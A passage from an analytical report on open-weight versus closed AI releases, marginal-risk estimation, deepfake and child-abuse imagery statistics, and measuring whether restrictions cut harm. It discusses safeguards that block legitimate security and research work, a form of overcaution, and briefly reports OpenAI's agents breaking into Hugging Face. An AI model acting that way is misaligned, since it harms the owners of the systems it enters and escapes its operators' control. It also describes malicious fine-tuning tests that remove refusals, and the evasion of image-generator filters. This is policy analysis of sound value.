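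The sixth was to state clearly what would count as High capability. OpenAI replied that it had written down thresholds in advance, but it didn't reveal them, which is a serious gap. METR noted that o3 had already beaten the expert scores on three of four biology tests, so its classification below High seemed to depend heavily on the fourth. If o3 was only just below the threshold, a model slightly worse than o3 doesn't have much of a safety margin.

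### How such a test supports a decision to publish

The test is useful because if OpenAI's specialists can't make the model dangerous with some of the best training methods available, a criminal with less money and skill probably can't either. Testing whether the model refuses harmful requests can't support that conclusion, because the criminal will remove the refusals first.

The developer needs to know how dangerous the altered model is and how much it adds to what people can already download. The table shows one proposed way to combine these two assessments.

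| The altered model | An open model is already about as capable | No open model comes close |
|---|---|---|
| Stays well below the danger threshold | Publish | Publishing is reasonable, but leave a wider margin for error |
| Reaches the threshold | Wait, and check that the other model really is as dangerous | Keep the weights closed |

OpenAI placed gpt-oss in the top left, at least for biology, and Epoch's index offers some independent support. The index gives gpt-oss-120b a score of 140.8, compared with 145.8 for Qwen3-235B, a Chinese open model released 11 days earlier, and 150 for OpenAI's GPT-5, released two days after gpt-oss. The margins of error are wide, and the index measures general ability rather than skill in biology, but OpenAI clearly wasn't releasing the weights of its best model.

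Wallace and colleagues trained gpt-oss to do harm but compared it with rival open models as released. This would make gpt-oss look more dangerous by comparison than it really was, which strengthens the claim that its release added little danger.

If developers consider only how much each release adds, a series of small steps can still lead to a dangerous model. Suppose ten developers in turn each publish a model three points better than the best open model before it. Each can say its own release made little difference, but the last model is 30 points better than the best open model at the start. Wallace and colleagues warn about this and say developers should also consider the absolute level of risk.

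The test result can also become out of date while the weights stay available. OpenAI used fairly simple surrounding software in its tests, and better software might correct some of the failures in hacking, such as poor time management. An attacker may have more resources than OpenAI assumed. METR gives the example of a biology start-up that retrains the model extensively and publishes the retrained model, which others then misuse. A developer should therefore require results far enough below the threshold to allow for a few years of better tools.

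### The case for openness

People who have the weights can examine a model without the developer's permission. They can look at what happens inside it, repeat an experiment a year later and publish results the developer dislikes. AISI says its research on model transparency depends partly on this kind of access. Seger and colleagues suggest giving researchers and auditors special access to closed models instead. That can work, but the developer usually chooses the researchers and decides what they see, as in METR's arrangement with Anthropic.

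Openness also helps competition, since other companies can build products on a published model without paying its developer for every request. Their control is still limited, because although they can adapt the model, training the next one takes a great deal of money.

Local control is the clearest practical benefit of open models. A hospital can run one on its own machines, so patients' records never leave the building. AISI notes that nobody can change or retire the hospital's copy, and the hospital pays only for the computing. Customers of a closed model are less secure because they have no copy of their own to fall back on if access is restricted, as happened when the US government restricted Claude Fable 5 in June 2026.

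Defenders sometimes need an open model because the safeguards on closed ones block their work. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, Hugging Face tried to investigate with US frontier models, but their safeguards stopped it. It used the open model GLM-5.2 instead, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). A good trusted-access scheme might have solved the problem, but only if Hugging Face had already passed the checks when the attack began.

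### The case for closure

Seger and colleagues argue that the comparison between open models and open-source software gets weaker as models become more capable. Supporters of open models often make this comparison because anyone can find and fix flaws in open-source software, and Seger and colleagues accept that openness has worked well for most software and most AI so far. But a programmer can often correct a software bug by changing a few lines, whereas researchers may need months to understand a fault in a model and may have no reliable fix. Meanwhile, attackers can remove the model's safeguards and train it for new harmful tasks.

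They conclude that some future models will be too dangerous to publish, "at least not initially". Such a model could become safe to publish once society has better defences. Someone who wants most models to be open could accept this fairly limited claim.

The disagreement is sharper over hacking, because the same skill helps both attackers and defenders. Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, argues in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* that a system that stops one attack can then stop millions more. Papadatos, a critic quoted in the article, calls this overstated, because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, while a hospital can't adapt that quickly.

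Evidence from Firefox supports Papadatos on speed. In October 2026 Epoch reported that GLM-5.3 had turned published security fixes for the browser into working attacks before users received the update, for six releases at roughly $1,000 each. In this case, attackers can use a published fix to find the flaw it repairs. Browser makers can respond by shortening the time between publishing a fix and delivering it, which would also help against attacks made with closed models.

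Openness is harder to defend in biology than in software security, because a company can send a software update to millions of computers in a day, but there's no equivalent for people's immune systems. A developer should therefore demand more evidence before publishing a model with dangerous biological skills than one that is good at finding bugs.

Companies on both sides of the argument have something to gain. In August, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, warned that open models with top hacking skills would probably "significantly accelerate the threat landscape", and linked to the launch page of GLM-5.3, a model from OpenAI's competitor Z.ai. Only weeks earlier, OpenAI's own closed models had broken into Hugging Face. Z.ai presented GLM-5.3 as a tool for defenders. These interests don't make either company's argument wrong, but they are a good reason to ask both for test results.

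The US government hasn't settled the question either. The White House's voluntary framework includes reviews of some closed frontier models for hacking risks but reportedly excludes open ones, where a mistake would be harder to correct. Axios reported in August that the Trump administration seemed to be considering ways to regulate open models.

### Hosted access first, weights later

A developer can keep a model's weights closed at first, host the model while studying how people use it, and publish the weights once it has reason to think that this is safe. Barrett, Newman and colleagues (2025) include staged release among the controls they recommend in *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models*.

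On 14 August 2026, Z.ai said it would hold back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting flaws. In the meantime, it sold hosted access and let selected security partners test the model in controlled environments. Z.ai admitted that it would have no control over how people changed or used the model after publication. By October, Epoch ranked GLM-5.3 as the best open model for hacking.

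Two weeks is long enough to find an obvious fault or test the model's refusals, but much too short for defenders to prepare, since Z.ai said its models had already found more than 2,400 flaws in other people's software. Z.ai had also announced a date without naming a result the model had to achieve, so outsiders couldn't tell what finding would have led the company to keep the weights closed.

A longer hosted stage before the weights are released would be more useful if the developer made the release depend on a test. The developer could train a copy of the model to be harmful, as OpenAI did, and publish the weights only if that copy's harmful capabilities stayed below a threshold announced in advance. Logs from the hosted service can't replace this test, because they mostly record what people manage to do with the safeguards on.

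A developer could also wait to release a model's weights until open models have caught up. On Epoch's index, GPT-5 scored 150 when it came out in August 2025, and the open model Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 the following April. By then, publishing GPT-5's weights would probably have added little to what people could do with a downloaded model, unless GPT-5 was still unusually good in a dangerous area such as biology. A developer may still have commercial reasons to keep an overtaken model closed, but if it cites safety, it should be able to name the dangerous skill in which the model is still ahead.

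## Measuring whether a restriction reduced harm

A developer that restricts a model for safety is claiming that people suffered less harm than they would have without the restriction. Nobody can observe what would have happened, so the developer has to estimate it:

harm avoided = harm expected without the restriction − harm that still happened, with any tool

The restriction was worthwhile if the harm avoided was greater than the benefits people lost.

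The harm has to be specific enough to count. "Misuse" is too vague, but two people could agree on how many fake sexual images of real people users posted in March. Counting harm done with any tool accounts for displacement, because a fraudster who moves to a rival's chatbot still adds to the total.

### Marginal risk in six steps

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) proposed a six-step method for estimating the marginal risk of publishing a model's weights. The table follows the paper's worked example, fake intimate images of real people.

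| Step | Their answer for fake intimate images |
|---|---|
| Identify the threat | Individuals and online groups alter pictures of celebrities and people they know |
| Describe the risk without open models | People already used Photoshop, and one earlier bot had made over 100,000 sexualised images of women |
| Describe the existing defences | Social media platforms can remove the images, and a nonprofit coordinates removals |
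| Look for evidence of marginal risk | Users can train open models to depict a specific person, and non-experts can then use the result |
| Ask how easily society can defend itself | The models run on a laptop, so nobody can stop their spread, but websites can remove versions made for abuse |
| State assumptions and uncertainties | People will go on misusing models that are already public, perhaps on small or encrypted platforms |

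They concluded that open models added considerable risk in this case. They found little added risk from using them to search automatically for software flaws, but that judgement is out of date, because an open model had turned published Firefox fixes into working attacks by October 2026.

Kapoor and colleagues also checked seven earlier studies, each about a different kind of misuse, and found the analysis incomplete in six. Four of the seven offered no evidence of marginal risk. The dangers they described could still be real, but the studies hadn't shown that open models increased them.

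The same method can be used to judge a restriction, because withholding a model could prevent at most the marginal risk of releasing it. Kapoor and colleagues say the method isn't a complete guide to release decisions, because it doesn't weigh that risk against the benefits of a release and can't cover risks that nobody has thought of.

OpenAI's comparison of gpt-oss with o3 and rival open models is a later example of the fourth step. The comparison is useful evidence about what gpt-oss can do, but it doesn't show how many people would use the model to cause harm.

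In November 2026, the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* reported that most evaluations still didn't systematically compare a model with the tools people already had. It also warned that a comparison on release day can't show how much harm will follow, because users can train the model further. It therefore recommends that developers test again after any major change to the model, its tools or the way they release it.

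### When the total rises and the rate falls

Even a careful count of misuse reports can support opposite conclusions. Suppose a company opens an image generator to 1 million early users and receives 40 reports of misuse in a month. After general release, it has 10 million users and receives 300 reports a month. The company can truthfully say that reports per user have fallen by a quarter, from 40 to 30 per million, while a critic can truthfully say that total monthly reports have risen more than sevenfold.

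The total better indicates how many people the product harms, while the rate is more useful for predicting what another million users would do if they resemble the current ones. But the fall in the rate may be due to chance, because with only 40 reports, the 95% range for the early rate is about 29 to 54 per million.

Reporting habits could change both figures. Early users are often testers who know how to report a problem. If they report half of all misuse and the general public reports a tenth, the actual totals were 80 cases in the early month and 3,000 in the later one, and the rate rises from 80 to 300 per million. The error can also go the other way if the company adds a prominent report button at general release, since reports may then rise while misuse falls.

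Displacement changes the figures again. Suppose that during the early stage, 10 million people who couldn't get access used a rival's generator, and 2,000 cases of misuse occurred there. After general release, 9 million of them switch to the company's product, leaving the rival with 1 million users and 500 cases.

| | Early access | General release |
|---|---|---|
| Reports | 40 | 300 |
| Reports per million users | 40 | 30 |
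| Actual cases on this product | 80 | 3,000 |
| Actual cases per million users | 80 | 300 |
| Actual cases on both products | 2,080 | 3,500 |
| Cases per million users of either | 189 | 318 |

If the company counted only its own cases, it would conclude that keeping the public out had prevented 2,920 cases a month. Counting cases from both products lowers the estimate to 1,420, which still assumes that nothing else changed.

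In May 2022, OpenAI published figures on violations by the few trusted users it had given access to its image generator, DALL·E 2, a month earlier. *DALL·E 2 research preview update* (Jang, 2022) reported that these users had made over 3 million images. Fewer than 0.05% of the images they downloaded or shared were flagged as possible violations, and human reviewers confirmed about 30% of those, or fewer than 150 per million images downloaded or shared.

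That's a low rate, but it came from trusted users, and it leaves out any violation that nobody flagged.

### DALL·E 2 and Stable Diffusion

The fullest real-world comparison of a restricted and an open release also involves DALL·E 2. Stability AI published the weights of Stable Diffusion, a rival image generator, four months after OpenAI's limited launch. *Video Deepfake Abuse* (Kamachee, Casper and colleagues, 2025) describes how the two companies' choices differed. OpenAI's *DALL·E 2* gives the dates of that model's wider release.

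| | DALL·E 2 | Stable Diffusion 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Trusted users from April 2022, then a gradual expansion to a beta release in July | Anyone could download the weights from August 2022 |
| Sexual images in the training data | OpenAI filtered them | A substantial amount remained, including images of child abuse |
| Filter on what users make | Runs on OpenAI's servers | Users could switch it off |
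| Response to misuse | OpenAI could suspend accounts | Stability AI had licence terms it couldn't enforce |

Researchers later got around some of DALL·E 2's safeguards, but Kamachee and colleagues know of no evidence that anyone used the model on a large scale to make fake intimate images of individuals. Versions of Stable Diffusion 1 became the main tools for making such images.

This is good evidence that OpenAI's whole set of measures worked better than Stability AI's. It can't show how much of the difference came from keeping the weights closed, because OpenAI also filtered the training data, checked requests and suspended users. People can still misuse a hosted model on a huge scale if its safeguards are poor, as they later did with Grok. DALL·E 2's record may also look better because some misuse moved to Stable Diffusion, which anyone frustrated by DALL·E 2's filters could download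 from August 2022.

Later versions of Stable Diffusion make it easier to isolate the effect of filtering training data, because all their weights were public. Stability AI removed adult content from the training data for version 2, released in November 2022. After users complained, it apparently included such content again in SDXL, released in July 2023, although it didn't say so. Kamachee and colleagues searched Civitai, a website where people share images and customised models, for sexual content made with each version.

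| | Version 1 | Version 2 | SDXL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search results for sexual images | At least 179,345 | 128 | Over 300,000 |
| Customised models with a sexual label | 37,075 | 186 | 19,015 |
| Sexual models for each non-sexual one | 0.49 | 0.20 | 0.69 |

The raw counts exaggerate the filter's effect because people hardly used version 2 for any purpose. Version 1 had about 200 times as many sexual models as version 2, but its ratio of sexual to non-sexual models was only about 2.5 times as high. These ratios imply that version 2 had fewer than 1,000 non-sexual models, compared with roughly 76,000 for version 1.

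The filter may be one reason, since some users said they had abandoned version 2 because it couldn't make sexual images. Others disliked how it handled celebrities and artists. Kamachee and colleagues acknowledge that changes in the model's design or in users' tastes may also have contributed.

The filter probably made version 2 less useful for abuse, but it may have barely reduced the total number of abusive images because anyone could still use version 1.

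### Counting deepfake models

In *Deepfakes on Demand*, Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025) counted customised models rather than images. They found 34,439 models on Civitai labelled "Celebrity", which people had downloaded about 14.9 million times since November 2022. Of the roughly 2,000 deepfake models they examined more closely, 96% depicted women. Some of the people depicted weren't famous, including one with fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers.

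Most of these models are small add-ons to an open model, so nobody could have made them without its weights. This connects the harm to open release more directly than any comparison of dates. But it can't show how many fake images people would have made with other tools if Stability AI had kept its weights private.

Civitai's users began uploading many more celebrity models in August 2024, when another company released the weights of an image generator called Flux. By December, they were uploading almost 2,400 a month. If Flux caused the increase, a new open model can add to misuse even when older ones are already available. But customising a model was also becoming cheaper and easier, which may explain some of the increase.

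Download counts are an uncertain measure of harm. Someone may download a model and never use it, or use it to make thousands of images. The "Celebrity" label also covers models that people use for harmless pictures, and the count leaves out models that people share privately.

Civitai's restriction is an example of displacement. Kamachee and colleagues report that in May 2025, after new regulations and pressure from payment companies, the site banned models designed to imitate real people. Users then re-uploaded more than 5,000 of them to Hugging Face. That is about 15% of the number Hawkins and colleagues had counted, so many of the others may have become harder to find. But the re-uploaded models could have been the most popular ones, and nobody could delete copies people had already downloaded.

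Kamachee and colleagues argue that making such tools harder to find still helps, because many people who misuse them are teenagers with little technical skill. They cite research on online piracy, in which removing links from search results raised legal sales by 11% to 14%. The argument is plausible, but we can't infer from piracy research how many would-be abusers give up.

### Three growth rates for one year

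The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that finds and removes images of child sexual abuse, publishes some of the most detailed figures on AI-generated abuse, but the growth rate for 2025 depends heavily on what is counted. IWF's *‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse reaches record high* (2026) gives the combined number of images and videos, The Independent's *Reports of AI-generated child sexual abuse imagery soar by 154%* (2026) gives the number of reports, and Fortune's *Internet Watch Foundation finds 260-fold increase in AI-generated CSAM* gives the number of videos.

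| What the IWF counted | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images and videos | About 7,000 (calculated from the change) | 8,029 | Up 14% |
| Reports containing such material | 193 | 491 | Up 154% |
| Videos | 13 | 3,443 | About 260 times as many |

If these figures use the same definitions, the number of still images fell by about a third in 2025. But the IWF assessed 6,310 illegal AI-generated images in the first half of 2026, compared with just over 4,500 in all of 2025, according to The Free Press Journal's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* (2026).

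The counts also depend on how well the IWF can recognise AI material. Its analysts rely partly on visible mistakes, according to Euronews' *‘Infinite violations’* (2026), so they may miss more of it as the models improve. Children's reports of suspected fakes reached 420 in the first half of 2026, more than the 397 in all of 2025, according to CADE Project's *Reports of fake sexual images involving children rise in the UK* (2026), but some of those images may have come from ordinary editing software.

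These figures are strong evidence of a serious and probably growing problem, but weak evidence about any particular release. The totals don't show which model people used. They also can't be compared with a count from before Stable Diffusion, because the IWF began monitoring AI material in early 2023, according to its *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse* (2026).

### A laboratory trial

A randomised trial avoids many of these problems because it assigns the tool at random. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial that tested whether language models help beginners do laboratory work that could be misused to cause harm.

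For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, researchers had 153 people with little laboratory experience work alone on tasks that modelled the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. All of them could search the internet, and 77, chosen at random, could also use the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI with safety classifiers switched off.

Four of those 77 (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 (6.6%) who had only the internet. With so few successes, the true effect is very uncertain. The 95% range runs from the models making success about a quarter as likely to making it 2.6 times as likely.

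The models seemed to help with parts of the work. At 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked, more people succeeded in the group with models than in the other group. In the group with models, 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% of the others. Combining the results of all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that the models made success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a range of 0.74 to 2.62. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

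A small uplift limits what a restriction can prevent. Suppose 1,000 beginners attempt the core tasks. If they succeeded at the same rate as the internet group, about 66 would succeed without a language model, and no restriction on models could stop them. The combined analysis estimated that models multiply successes on the core tasks by 1.32, which would add about 21. A perfect restriction would prevent those 21, or about 89 at the top of the estimated range. If half of the 21 could get the same help from an open model, restricting closed models would prevent only about 10.

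These figures don't predict the number of attacks, because the researchers supplied the laboratory and materials, simplified some of the work and didn't ask anyone to join the tasks into a complete project. If a single successful attack could start an epidemic, preventing even a few would matter a great deal.

The trial was also too small to settle how much the models it tested help, let alone today's models. The researchers had planned for success rates of 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them. At the rates they saw, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

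The models in the trial are also more than a year old now. Many participants struggled to assemble DNA because the models often gave them wrong sequences and materials, and newer models may make fewer of these mistakes. The participants had only four hours of training, and people have since had more practice with the tools. Hong and colleagues warn against using their results as a worst-case estimate. A developer therefore shouldn't cite the trial as proof that a 2026 model is safe to release, or use it to claim that withholding one has prevented many attacks.

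### What restrictions cost

A restriction can also prevent useful work. Outsiders can't do some kinds of research without a model's weights, and Kapoor and colleagues add that companies regularly retire closed models, so others can't repeat earlier experiments.

Safeguards can block research even when a model is available. Kapoor and colleagues mention a group that wanted to simulate human behaviour, including abusive speech, and used models without safety filters because most closed models would have suppressed those answers. The laboratory trial also needed models with their classifiers turned off.

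These examples show that restrictions obstruct research, but not how much. Studies that researchers never began are much harder to count than reports of misuse. Publishing the weights wouldn't remove every obstacle, since a researcher who wants to know where a model's biases came from also needs its training data.

Defenders can lose out in the same way. Safeguards blocked Hugging Face's investigation of the July break-in, for example, but one case can't show how common this is.

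A developer could use its own logs to estimate how much legitimate work its safeguards block. Suppose they block 10,000 security requests in a month, and reviewers judge 180 of a random sample of 200 to be legitimate. The safeguards probably blocked about 9,000 legitimate requests. The developer could then ask some of those users whether they finished the work another way, because a ten-minute delay matters much less than an investigation they had to abandon.

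Filtering out a model's ability to make abusive sexual images also prevents some lawful uses. Kamachee and colleagues point out that a model needs nearly the same abilities to make sexual images of consenting adults.

A blocked investigation and a prevented deepfake have no natural common unit. Publishing the two estimates separately is more honest than combining them into a single score, and it lets readers who weigh the two differently use the figures.

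### Records to fix before launch

Outsiders can rarely reconstruct evidence that a developer did not record. Kamachee and colleagues asked the developers of ten popular open video models how they had reduced the risk of fake intimate images, and only one sent a reply, which was brief. A developer that wants others to be able to judge whether its restriction reduced harm should decide before launch what it will record.

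| Record | What to decide in advance | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| The harm | What counts as a case, and whether to count images, reports or victims | One year can have three very different growth rates |
| The starting point | How much of this harm already happens, including with other tools | Nobody can collect this after the launch |
| Use | The number of users and of images or requests each month | Readers can calculate both totals and rates |
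| Detection | How often staff will plant test cases, and how they will report the share caught | A fall in reports may mean that detection got worse |
| Displacement | Which rival products and websites an outsider will monitor | Misuse may have moved |
| Costs | How reviewers will sample blocked requests and rejected applicants | Legitimate users may have lost more than the restriction saved |
| Changes | A dated log of changes to price, access and safeguards | Several changes at once are hard to separate, as with Grok |

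Accounting for the detection rate can reverse a conclusion about whether harm fell. Suppose a company finds 400 abusive images in January and 300 in June, but its system caught 80% of planted test images in January and only 40% in June. There were probably about 500 abusive images in January and 750 in June.

The company should also state what result would show that the restriction failed, and give a dated copy of the whole plan to someone outside the company. It can change the plan later, as long as it publishes both versions. Hong and colleagues registered their main measure before the trial began, so readers know that the finding of no significant difference came from the planned test, and that the researchers added the more encouraging estimate of 1.4 times afterwards.
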